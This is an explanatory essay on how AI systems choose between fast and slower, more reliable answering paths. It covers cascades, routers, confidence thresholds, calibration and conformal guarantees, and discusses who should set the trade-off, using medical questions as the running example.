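# Who should decide when an AI trades reliability for speed at runtime

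## What is traded, and who can make the choice

Many AI systems can handle the same request in more than one way. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It can start on the answer immediately, or it can first write out lengthy working in which it tries steps and checks them. The working takes time and computing power, but it often makes the answer more accurate. The fast path is the quicker, less reliable way to handle a request, and the slow path is the slower, more careful way. Somebody or something has to choose between them for every request, often without the user seeing it.

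Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for her back pain. On the fast path, text starts to appear after about a second. On the slow path, she sees a notice that the model is thinking, waits perhaps thirty seconds, and then reads a paragraph that looks much like the fast one. Both will probably tell her that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, because these drugs are so well known. If she also has failing kidneys and takes six other medicines, the answers may differ, and she can't tell from reading the fast one whether another half minute would have changed the advice. The pause before an answer has also become a poor clue to how long the model thinks, because since October GPT-6 has been able to begin answering while it is still thinking and add further findings later, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

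Questions like hers are common. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Most of the answers they read probably come from the fast path. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI says it runs its safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings to capture "the vast majority of usage".

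### Reliability, latency and computing cost

Reliability depends on how often the answers are right and how bad the wrong ones are. A system that misspells a drug's name in one answer out of fifty is safer than one that misses a fatal interaction in one out of a hundred, although its error rate is twice as high. Most benchmarks report only the error rate. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, partly accounts for severity by counting responses with at least one major factual error. The share was 11.6% for the fast model and 4.8% for the thinking model.

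Latency is the time between a request and its answer. Computing cost is what the provider, the company that builds and serves the model, spends on processors and electricity to produce that answer. The two usually rise and fall together, because every token requires a pass through the model's billions of parameters, which occupies a processor the provider must own or rent. A thousand tokens of intermediate reasoning therefore increase both latency and cost. A smaller model reduces both because it does less arithmetic per token.

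*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on 500 hard mathematics questions. The reasoning models made far fewer errors, but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) tested putting a faster model in front of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. When the faster model handled half the questions, latency fell by about 27% and cost by about 36%. When it handled three-quarters, they fell by about 55% and 64%.

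A provider that sends a request down the fast path to please an impatient user also saves money, and an outsider cannot tell from the result which motive was at work. Speed and savings do not always go together, though. In September 2026 OpenAI began selling a $500-a-month plan with access to "Ultrafast", a quicker service tier for its GPT-6 Astra model, so those customers pay money for speed instead of accepting more errors.

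### Speed that leaves the answer alone

Some speed costs no accuracy at all. When many requests open with the same text, such as a hospital's standing instructions to its chatbot, the provider can store the calculations for that opening and reuse them. This is prompt caching, and the model works through the rest of the request just as it would have done anyway. (Storing finished answers and serving them to similar-looking questions is another matter, since the new question may differ in the one detail that counts.)

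Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small model draft the next few tokens and the large model check the whole draft in a single pass, which takes about as long as the large model needs to write one token. In the standard method, the system keeps a drafted token x with probability min(1, q_large(x) / q_small(x)), where q_small(x) and q_large(x) are the probabilities that the two models give to x. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement at random, with chances proportional to max(0, q_large − q_small), which makes up exactly for the tokens that the small model proposes too seldom. Every token then appears as often as it would have if the large model had written alone. A provider can also loosen the check to keep drafted tokens that are merely plausible, which gains more speed but introduces more errors.

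Better models can also increase speed. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its November 2026 models give better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If so, users of the older models can get faster and better answers by switching to the new ones.

Applied strictly, these methods leave nobody worse off, so they don't raise the question of who should decide. That question arises when a system uses a weaker model, cuts its reasoning short or skips a check. The person waiting sees a faster answer in every case.

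### The basic rule

Whether the slow path is worth its delay depends on four things. Let p_fast and p_slow be the chances that each path gives a right answer, L the loss if the answer is wrong, c the cost of one second's delay, and Δt the extra seconds that the slow path takes. The expected loss on the fast path is (1 − p_fast) × L. On the slow path it is (1 − p_slow) × L, plus c × Δt for the wait. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule: use the slow path when

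(p_slow − p_fast) × L > c × Δt.

A medical study provides usable values for p. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 193 questions from a British postgraduate medical exam, three times each in its quick Instant mode and its slower Thinking mode. Instant answered 94.8% correctly and Thinking 97.2%, a gap of 0.024. If the slower mode takes 29 seconds longer and the user's time is worth $1 a minute, a figure Zellinger and Thomson use for a hospital, the delay costs about 48 cents.

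For a trivial question, such as the year a film came out, a mistake might cost the asker a dollar in a lost bet. The slow path's expected benefit is then 0.024 × $1, or 2.4 cents, far below the 48-cent cost of waiting, so the fast path is better. For the warfarin question, a mistake might cost $10,000 for a hospital stay with internal bleeding. The expected benefit is then $240, about 500 times the cost of waiting. With these numbers the two paths break even at a loss of about $20, and many everyday questions about money, law or health must lie above that.

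The figures are rough because they come from exam questions rather than drug-interaction queries. The gap between the two modes is also uncertain. Their majority answers differed in correctness on only seven questions, too few for statistical significance, and Thinking was right on six of them. The rule also simplifies by treating all wrong answers to a question as equally bad and every second of delay as equally bad, and it leaves out the cost of computing. If the party applying the rule pays for the computing, that extra cost belongs on the right-hand side.

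Zellinger and Thomson use a fuller version that counts the cost of computing, latency and any error in each answer. On their mathematics questions, when waiting cost nothing, reasoning models came out ahead once a mistake cost more than a few cents (the paper gives the threshold as both one cent and twenty cents). When waiting cost $5 a minute, the threshold was about $10. They conclude that businesses automating serious work should typically use the most powerful model available, since errors will cost them far more than computing does. The arithmetic seems sound for that kind of work, but they did not test settings such as web shops, where a delay of a tenth of a second can lose a customer.

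### When waiting buys little, or does harm

The rule depends on the gap p_slow − p_fast, which is close to zero on some tasks. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, gave GPT-5 fifty difficult X-rays and scans at three levels of reasoning effort. It scored 25%, 25% and 26%, while the average time per case rose from about 10 seconds to 29 and then 66. Board-certified radiologists scored 83%. More reasoning did not help a model that could not read the images properly. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test using simulated online medical consultations, also found no steady improvement as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned harder, though costs rose in some cases.

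The gap also varies by product. In *Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy*, switching on the thinking mode added 16.9 percentage points for ChatGPT-5 but only 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.1 for Grok 4. Training changes the gap too, and not always in the same direction. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes thinking and non-thinking versions of a medical model trained from the same base. On a hard test of open-ended health conversations, the thinking version's lead grew from 0.85 points to 9.61 with training, but on multiple-choice exams the non-thinking version improved more. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the quick GPT-5.5 Instant matched the company's best thinking models on its most challenging health evaluations. A rule of thumb about which questions need the thinking mode can therefore be out of date within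 months.

A slow answer can also be wrong in a different way from a fast one. Diyasena and colleagues found that Instant's mistakes came largely from misreading the question or favouring familiar diagnoses, while a larger share of Thinking's came from flawed chains of reasoning. A reader who takes the long wait as a sign of care may be less inclined to check the reasoning.

In other settings, the delay itself is dangerous. Cooper, Levy and De Sa (2021), in *Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-Offs and Accountability in Distributed ML Systems*, point out that waiting is an action with consequences. For a self-driving car, spending an extra half-second confirming that the shape ahead is a pedestrian could be catastrophic. The same car approaching a deep pothole may do better to slow down and look properly. A nurse with a patient in seizure might reasonably set c, the price of delay in the rule, at $100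 a second. The 29 seconds would then cost $2,900, more than the $240 that the slow path was worth in the warfarin case, so the fast path would be better even though the stakes are just as grave.

### Who holds which part of the rule

Applying the rule requires knowing all of its quantities, and different people know different ones. Five parties could make the choice: the user, the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use, such as a hospital or a shop), the provider, the model, and a public authority.

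The user has the best view of L and c, because she knows whether she is idly curious or has the tablet in her hand. But she may not know that her question is dangerous, which could be why she is asking. ChatGPT gives her some control. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, paying users got a slider for how much thought goes into an answer and free users got a "Think" button. She cannot see p, however. Even Diyasena and colleagues, who compared two modes, could not find out how OpenAI had configured them. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, which tested the model on intensive-care patients' medication lists, could not establish exactly which version had answered.

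Deployers know the setting in which a model is used. A hospital can tell that its questions are mostly serious without reading any of them. Deployers can also act on that knowledge, since developers who build on OpenAI's models can set the level of effort in their own software, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) explains. However, the loss L that a deployer bears from an error is its own, not the user's. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of a diagnostic error from malpractice suits. They multiply an average payout of about $500,000 by a chance of roughly 1 in 1,500 that an error leads to a suit, which gives $333. The patient's loss affects this figure only through the courts.

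The provider builds both paths and, for subscribers on a flat fee, pays for the computing. It can also measure p across its traffic, but only as an average. At GPT-5's launch price of $10 per million output tokens, 3,000 tokens of working cost three cents. That is negligible for the woman on warfarin, but spending it once a week on each of 300 million people with a health question would come to $9 million a week. In the first GPT-5 system, the provider made the choice through a router, a component that OpenAI said quickly decides which model to use.

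The model is best placed to estimate p for a particular request, and it can act on that estimate by working longer or stopping early. But the estimate can be inaccurate. *General Decision Models* (2026) compared models' confidence with their results on 200 medical exam questions. Confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 27 percentage points for the small Qwen3.5-4B without thinking, and by 3 points for GLM-5.3-Flash with thinking. No model can determine L from a request that does not mention the stakes.

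A public authority does not see individual requests, but it can consider losses to people who are neither users nor customers, and it can set a minimum level of care for a kind of task. Cooper and colleagues describe two ways American regulators already handle the same tension between speed and certainty. The Food and Drug Administration requires drug companies to run trials before they sell a drug, and accepts the delay. The road-safety regulator lets manufacturers certify their own cars and relies mainly on recalls afterwards. Cooper and colleagues want engineers to build tools that show policymakers how a machine-learning system balances accuracy against speed, so that technical experts do not make the choice alone.

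## Cascades: when a quick answer is accepted

The basic rule depends on how likely the fast path is to get a particular request right, which is easier to estimate once it has produced an answer. In a cascade, a cheap model answers every request first. A scorer then estimates how likely that answer is to be right. If this confidence score reaches a threshold, the user gets the cheap model's answer. Otherwise, the system escalates the request to a stronger model.

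Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested cascades for Khan Academy, an online learning platform whose chatbot asks students to explain their mathematics. The models judged whether a student's explanation met one criterion of a marking scheme, in 2,100 cases that three experts had marked. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote a sentence of reasoning, then a verdict, then the probability from 0 to 100 that the verdict was correct. With the confidence threshold at 77, the cascade kept 93% of Haiku's verdicts and sent the other 139 cases to the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement with the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.783 for Haiku alone, 0.802 for the cascade and 0.819 for Opus alone. The cascade cost 76% less than Opus alone and cut the median wait from 5.3 seconds to 2.1.

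The median hardly reflects the escalated cases, which have to wait for both models in turn. The slowest 5% of the cascade's verdicts took more than 8.2 seconds, compared with 2.9 for Haiku alone. On the escalated cases, Opus's agreement with the experts was only 0.471, though Haiku's was just 0.211. Burleigh had decided that the cascade's agreement should stay within 0.02 of Opus's, and 77 was the cheapest efficient threshold that met this tolerance. A school with a stricter tolerance would have needed a higher threshold and a larger budget.

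### Where the score comes from

Haiku's score was self-reported. The model generates it in the same response as the answer, so it takes almost no extra computation, and the method works with any model that can follow the instruction.

Another source is the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it picked. A low average may mean that the model is unsure of the facts, or only that there were many ways to word the sentence. A deployer may also be unable to see these probabilities, even though the provider has them. Burleigh notes that Anthropic's interface does not reveal them and that OpenAI's does not for reasoning models such as GPT-5.4.

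A system can also ask the cheap model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) takes 16 answers per question. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but 16 runs of a cheap model can cost more than one run of an expensive one.

The remaining option is a separate judge, usually a small model trained on earlier answers whose correctness is known. There is some reason to prefer a judge other than the model that gave the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it came from the assistant than when it came from the user. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user gave them and as high as 60% when the assistant did.

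Whatever its source, a score is useful only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Burleigh found 0.857 for Haiku, 0.757 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano and 0.678 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Nano's scores were too low, so its cascade escalated 47% of cases. Flash-Lite gave only three different scores in 2,100 cases, nearly all of them close to 100, and its cascade could not match the larger Gemini model's accuracy at any threshold.

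The same test can happen inside a single network. A language model passes each request through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and normally gives its prediction after the last. With early exit, as *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) describes it for classification, the system makes a provisional prediction after each layer and stops once the most likely label's probability exceeds a threshold. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) traces the framework to Elbayad and colleagues, who in 2020 let the number of layers used vary from token to token. It attributes the study of confidence thresholds for early exit to Schuster and colleagues in 2022.

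Early exit usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and engineers decide how much loss to accept. *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference* (2026) compares methods by the speed they gain for a 2% or a 4% loss of accuracy. On one set of product reviews, a rival method, LayerSkip, was faster at a 2% loss but not at 4%. An outsider would find this choice harder to detect than a switch between two models, because the same model answers either way.

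### Chow's rule and FrugalGPT

The theory comes from pattern recognition, where C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a system should decline to classify a doubtful case. Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong label and r for a refusal, and let p be the probability that the best available label is right. The average penalty for labelling is then 1 − p, so the system should refuse when 1 − p is greater than r, that is, when p is below 1 − r. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of r = 0.2. The system then labels a case only if p is above 0.8, so it makes the same decision whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

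A cascade sends a question to the slow path instead of refusing to answer it. If the slow path were always right, r would be the cost of the delay divided by the loss from an error, and the threshold for accepting the quick answer would be 1 − (c × Δt) / L. With the 48-cent delay from the warfarin example, the threshold is 52% for the film question, where an error costs $1, 97.6% for an error that costs $20, and 99.995% for the $10,000 hospital stay. No single threshold suits all three, and a model that reports confidence in whole percentages cannot express the last one.

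Slow models make mistakes too, so escalation is worth less than this suggests when the stronger model would also fail. Chow also assumed that the probabilities, including p, are fully known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that they are usually unknown in real problems. Confidence scores in a language-model cascade are always estimates, and a survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), concludes that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the scores are only estimates.

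*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made the cascade popular for language models at a time when commercial models' fees differed by as much as a factor of 100. Its system learned which combination of models to use for different queries. It matched the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98% lower cost, or beat GPT-4's accuracy by 4% at the same cost.

Those were best cases. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, compared cascades more broadly, using eight models, five benchmarks and nine kinds of score. Two-model cascades beat the best single model for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Adding a third model raised accuracy by at most 0.43 points and usually lowered it slightly. Bouchard attributes this to what the scores measure. With simulated scores that reflected only whether the current model was right, a third model helped on four of the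 five benchmarks. When the simulated scores also reflected how hard the question was for every model, the benefit disappeared, because the system then escalated many questions that the later models also got wrong.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shows that the savings from a cascade depend heavily on the task. It tested cascades in which a cheap model, built to choose between fixed options, graded texts first and passed some cases to a large language model. On seven test sets, the cascade matched the best language-model judge for less than half its cost, and on one of them for 5.6%. On another test set, the best cascade sent 98.5% of cases to the expensive model, so it could save almost nothing.

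### The price inside a threshold

Every threshold sets how much extra time is spent to avoid each error, even if nobody has written that figure down. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 requests arrive and the fast model gets 150 wrong. A fast answer takes 1 second, and escalation adds 20 more.

| Setting | Escalated | Fast errors caught | Slow model's errors | Wrong answers in all | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
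| No escalation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 1 second |
| Loose threshold | 100 | 55 | 20 | 115 | 3 seconds |
| Strict threshold | 300 | 110 | 40 | 80 | 7 seconds |

With the strict threshold, 40 of the fast model's errors get through and the slow model adds 40 of its own. Loosening the threshold saves 4 seconds per request, or 4,000 seconds in all, but produces 35 more wrong answers. That is about 114 seconds saved per extra error, so whoever chose the loose threshold valued avoiding an error at less than about 114 seconds of waiting. They also valued it at more than about 57 seconds, because the loose threshold adds 2,000 seconds compared with no escalation and avoids 35 errors. If a minute of waiting is worth $1, they valued avoiding an error at between 95 cents and $1.90, which is reasonable for the film question but absurdly low for the warfarin one.

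The calculation is different for the provider. If a slow run costs three cents, as estimated earlier, the loose threshold saves the provider $6 on 200 runs, or 17 cents for each extra wrong answer.

Economists call such a figure a shadow price. Bouchard proves that when a cascade's several thresholds are all set optimally, the last bit of accuracy costs the same at each of them. If it were cheaper at one, the designer could escalate more there and less elsewhere, and gain accuracy for the same money. Zellinger and Thomson prove, under some technical conditions, that every efficient setting is the best one for some set of prices. Many real thresholds are probably left over from an early test and aren't efficient. The implied price then describes how the system treats its users, whether or not anyone intended it.

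How good a bargain the cascade offers depends on the score. Zellinger and Thomson give its error rate as

e_cascade = (1 − d) × e_fast + d × e_slow + Cov(D, E_slow) − Cov(D, E_fast).

Here d is the share of requests escalated, and e_fast and e_slow are the two models' error rates across all requests. D equals 1 when the system escalates a request, and E_fast and E_slow equal 1 when the corresponding model would get it wrong. The first two terms give the error rate if the system escalated at random. The covariances measure how far escalation coincides with each model's errors. In the invented example, escalating 300 requests at random would catch about 45 of the fast model's 150 errors, while the strict threshold catches 110. The difference, 65 per thousand requests, is the last covariance, 0.065. The other covariance raises the cascade's error rate when the escalated requests are hard for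 the slow model too.

On difficult mathematics questions, Zellinger and Thomson found that using the large model for everything generally beat a cascade once an error cost more than 10 cents, if waiting cost nothing. That threshold rose to $10 when waiting cost 50 cents a minute, and to $1,000 when it cost $10 a minute. They suggest that it may be better to avoid cascades for medical diagnosis. One cascade, however, beat the large model in most scenarios with errors costing up to $10,000. Its first model, Llama 3.1 405B, performed poorly on its own but was unusually good at recognising its own mistakes. The same model marked the answers in the experiment, which may have made it look better than it was, though the marking used reference answers that it did not have when checking itself.

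### Calibration and confident errors

A deployer who sets the threshold at 90 probably expects about nine in ten of the answers scored 90 to be right. A score with this property is calibrated. If only seven in ten are right, the system is accepting three times as many errors at that score as the deployer expects. A score can be far too high throughout and still rank right answers above wrong ones. Raising the threshold will then help, but somebody needs answers already known to be right or wrong to choose the new threshold.

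ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the self-reported confidence of 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing among four options while honestly stating 25% earns 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

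This is a problem for cascades, because they use the fast model's confidence to decide whether to accept its answer. Within each generation of a model family, the larger model was better calibrated. GPT-5 was also less well calibrated at low reasoning effort (0.141) than at its standard setting (0.117). A cheap, quick model is therefore likely to be worse both at answering and at judging when its answer is good enough.

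Strong models also overestimate themselves when the work is hard enough. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometry. On average, the model gave itself a 61.7% chance of success, but it resolved 10.3% of the conjectures. It tended to give higher chances to the ones it did resolve, so the ranking held some information. Even so, a threshold that took the percentages at face value would have failed badly.

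A cascade cannot correct errors with high scores, because those requests never reach the slow model. In the invented example, there are 40 such errors even at the strict setting. They appear to be common in practice. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) from the models of six AI companies came with a stated confidence of 80 or more. Under a provisional rescoring that reclassified some answers as right, the share fell to about half. Raising the threshold catches some confident errors, but each increase also escalates many good answers, and a wrong answer scored at 100 passes any threshold. Finding it requires a separate check on accepted answers.

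### Languages and groups

A threshold that works well on average can treat some people much worse than others. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, measured this on services from three companies that return a probability for each option in a fixed list. They took 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages, and used a 90% threshold for every language. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna recognised "hey siri what's the time" as a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese. Its confidence was 98% in English, 52% in Swahili and 30% in Javanese, so only the English speaker would have got an immediate answer.

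Across the whole study, among requests that a service got right in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. Overall, gpt-6-luna handled 59% of the English requests automatically, 36% of the Swahili and 27% of the Javanese. A standard measure of calibration showed no detectable difference between English and the other languages on that service, so a deployer who checked only calibration would have missed the gap. Translating requests into English first reduced the gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

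In that study the automatic answers were seldom wrong in any language, and the unfairness was in who had to wait. A threshold can cause the opposite harm by accepting answers it should have stopped. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Vangala (2026) trained a small classifier on news and tweets in African languages and chose its thresholds so that the right label would pass 90% of the time. With one threshold for all languages, the right label passed 90% of the time on average but only 77.5% of the time for Somali news. They also tested the classifier on tweets in two languages it had never seen, Oromo and Tigrinya. It labelled 9.3% and 16.8% of them without human help, and those labels were right about a third of the time, no better than picking one of the three labels at random.

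Separate thresholds brought every language to about 90%, and 100 to 200 labelled examples per language were enough to set them. But they increased human review unevenly, and the share of Somali articles that needed a person rose from 9.5% to 42.9%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar result with a method that keeps every group's error rate within the same limit. A group for which the model is often wrong gets fewer automatic answers, so in a cascade its members would wait longer. Somebody has to decide whether equal error rates or equal waits matter more, because a threshold cannot provide both when the model is worse at one group's requests.

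The same thing can happen with rare topics. The strict setting in the invented example gives 80 wrong answers in 1,000. If 50 of the 1,000 questions were about rare diseases, all 50 could be among those wrong answers without changing the average.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A deployer who sets a threshold by trial and error cannot promise any particular error rate. With a family of methods called conformal prediction, the deployer chooses the error rate first and derives the threshold from it. Dou and colleagues apply conformal prediction to cascades of models that answer multiple-choice questions. The deployer picks an error budget α, say 10%, and collects questions with known answers. For each question, the system takes 16 answers from the model and computes 1 minus the share that are correct, so a high number means the model was rarely right.

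When the numbers for n such questions are listed from lowest to highest, the threshold is the one in position (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up. For 199 questions and a budget of 10%, it is the 180th. When a new question arrives, the system computes the same number for every option and keeps those at or below the threshold. If exactly one option remains, the cascade accepts it; otherwise, it escalates to the stronger model. Suppose ten of the 16 answers are A, four are B, and C and D get one each. The numbers are then 0.375 for A, 0.75 for B and about 0.94 for the others. A threshold of 0.5 leaves only A, so the cascade accepts it, while a threshold of 0.8 leaves A and B, so the cascade escalates.

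The guarantee assumes that the new question is of the same kind as the 199 old ones. The number for its correct option is then equally likely to fall in any of the 200 positions, so the chance that it lands above the 180th and the correct option drops out is at most 20 in 200. This limit holds however badly calibrated the model is, and poor scores lead to more escalation instead of more errors.

The guarantee is weaker with several stages because each can make its own mistakes. For two stages, the proven limit is twice the budget. In tests on two Llama models with a 10% budget, the rate of lost right answers stayed within two points of the target on six of eight benchmarks, but reached 13.0% on a set of medical questions and 12.4% on a set of science questions. A deployer who needs a guaranteed limit of 10% across two stages would have to set the budget for each at 5%.

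Conformal risk control directly limits the expected rate of a chosen error. In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) fix the thresholds first and then run the cascade on n fresh requests with known answers. They count the wrong answers that a stage accepted (m) and approve the stage only if (m + 1) / (n + 1) is within the stage's share of the error budget. Adding 1 to both counts assumes that the next request will go wrong. If we apply this test to the whole cascade in the invented example and count every delivered answer as accepted, the strict threshold gives 81 / 1,001, or 8.1%, and the loose one gives 116 / 1,001, or 11.6%. With an error budget of 10%, only the strict threshold would pass.

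This guarantee limits wrong accepted answers as a share of all requests, averaged over the possible test samples. Sun and colleagues give the example of a stage that accepts 10 of 100 requests and gets two wrong. The stage adds 2 percentage points to the system's error rate, but a user who receives one of its answers faces a 20% chance of error. When every stage declines a request, the system still delivers its highest-scoring answer, and errors in those answers do not count towards the limit. The guarantee no longer holds if a deployer tries several budgets and reports the one that passed.

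Certifying a low error rate also takes a lot of data. To certify a stage at one error in 10,000, a deployer would need at least 9,999 marked requests with no mistakes. Sun and colleagues report their main results at a risk budget of 45%, where their method and a simpler rival both passed on all three benchmarks. Actual risk was much lower, at 16.7% on a test of general knowledge, but the method certified only the 45% figure, which a hospital could hardly advertise.

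All these guarantees assume that future requests resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Strictly, the old and new requests must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. Even a modest departure can lower the rate. When Vangala and Vangala set thresholds on the official development portion of the tweet collection and tested on the official test portion, the rate for Moroccan Arabic fell from the promised 90% to 79.8%. Shuffling the two portions together restored it. A hospital's chatbot could face a larger change when a new disease appears, or when the provider replaces the fast model and the meaning of its scores changes. People can also break the assumption on purpose. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) did so with text crafted to mislead both the fast model and the scorer.

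Dou and colleagues say that a cascade facing such shifts needs to be recalibrated while it is in use. Recalibration requires a steady supply of recent requests with reliable answers, and a hospital would probably have to pay clinicians to mark them.

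## Routers: choosing a model before any answer exists

A router chooses a model from the request alone, so it has to predict whether the faster model's answer will be good enough. A cascade spends time generating that answer before checking it.

In the invented example of 1,000 requests, the cascade with the strict threshold escalated 300. The people who sent those waited 21 seconds each, and the mean wait across all requests was 7 seconds. A router that sent 300 requests straight to the slow model would cut those waits to 20 seconds and the mean to 6.7 seconds, but the time spent routing is extra and can cancel the gain. Lo, in *Auto Router v1.97*, timed a small language model doing this job for LiteLLM, a company that makes routing software, and it took about 0.6 seconds on a typical request. That would raise the mean to 7.3 seconds, and people with easy requests would wait 1.6 seconds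 instead of 1. A router built from simple rules adds far less time.

A router also has less information than a cascade. If a cheap model gives four different answers to the question about warfarin and failing kidneys, a cascade can detect the disagreement and escalate. A router can only estimate how well the model usually does on similar questions. But a router does not depend on the cheap model's confidence scores, so it could still use Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose scores were no help in Burleigh's cascade.

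Businesses use routers mainly to save money. According to Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026), companies say routing reduces the cost of running models by double-digit percentages, in some cases up to 30%.

### From request to choice

Microsoft sells a router that covers more than 40 models. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* explains that the router first drops models that cannot serve the request, for example because they do not accept images. It then uses the request, the deployer's standing instructions, the available tools and the conversation so far to estimate how well each remaining model would answer. The deployer sets a mode in advance (quality, cost or a balance of the two), which determines how far a better expected answer can justify a higher price.

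The estimate can come from several kinds of classifier. The simplest gives points for features of the text, such as computer code or a phrase like "step by step". Another compares the request with stored examples whose best model is already known. A small language model can read the request and assign it a difficulty level. Engineers can also train a model to predict each candidate model's chance of success.

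With only two models, the router's choice also depends on a threshold. The router estimates p_slow − p_fast and, under the basic rule, should use the slow path when that estimate exceeds (c × Δt) / L. As in a cascade, no single threshold suits both the film question and the warfarin question.

In commercial routers the deployer usually has some control over the threshold, though it is rarely described as one. Customers of OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one service, set the balance between cost and quality on a scale of 0 to 10. Its router chose Google's cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about a third of the time and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5 about a tenth of the time, according to the Chinese-language article *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*. The person who typed the request does not set the balance. Microsoft's router names the model in each response, but the name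 goes to the deployer's software, so a patient using a hospital's chatbot sees it only if the hospital decides to show it.

### What routers learn from

To build a router, developers need example requests labelled by whether the cheap model was good enough. These labels come mainly from people's preferences between answers, tests of correctness, and users' behaviour.

RouteLLM, a set of routers that Ong, Almahairi and colleagues published in 2024, learned from preferences, mostly votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers to their own question and choose the better one. Each router estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would win such a vote, and uses the strong model if that probability reaches a threshold. The votes are plentiful and cover many kinds of questions, but voters can judge only what they can see. The woman on warfarin, for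 example, could not tell the careful answer from the quick one.

Correctness is a better measure where somebody can check it. Exam questions have answer keys, and programs have tests. For a longer task, a developer can rerun it with the cheap model at one step and see whether it still succeeds. Many everyday requests have no such check, including most personal questions about health, money or law.

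Cursor, the maker of a popular programming tool, bases its routing on user behaviour. According to O'Keefe and Volkov's *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*, the company collected hundreds of thousands of turns from live traffic and looked at what the user did next. It counted moving on to another task as a strong sign of success and correcting the system as a strong sign of failure. Cursor used these signals to train Compass, which predicts how likely the user is to be satisfied, and it treats this estimate as a measure of how complex the request is. Of the turns Compass rated most likely to succeed, 96% brought a positive signal, compared with 71% of those it rated least likely.

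When a request looks complex enough for a stronger model, Cursor's router can use one only if the data give roughly 75% confidence that it does better than the cheap model in that category of work. If the evidence is thin, the request stays with the cheap model. That seems a reasonable way to spend a budget on common work, but in a rare category the evidence may stay thin for a long time, even if the stronger model would help a great deal.

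Whether moving on is a good sign depends on how soon users discover mistakes. A programmer often finds out within minutes that the code does not run, and comes back to complain. Someone who gets wrong but plausible advice about her medicines closes the window and takes the tablet, and a router trained this way would count that as a success.

### GPT-5's router

ChatGPT's router made the idea widely known. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a system with a fast model for most questions, a thinking model for harder ones, and a router to choose between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists four factors in the router's choice: the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit intent, such as a user writing "think hard about this". The list does not include how serious a mistake would be. A user could ask for careful thought when a mistake would be serious,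 but only if she knew that it would be.

According to the system card, OpenAI also continuously trained the router on when users switched models, how often people preferred one response to another, and measured correctness. The router thus drew on all three sources described above, and its behaviour could change from week to week without announcement.

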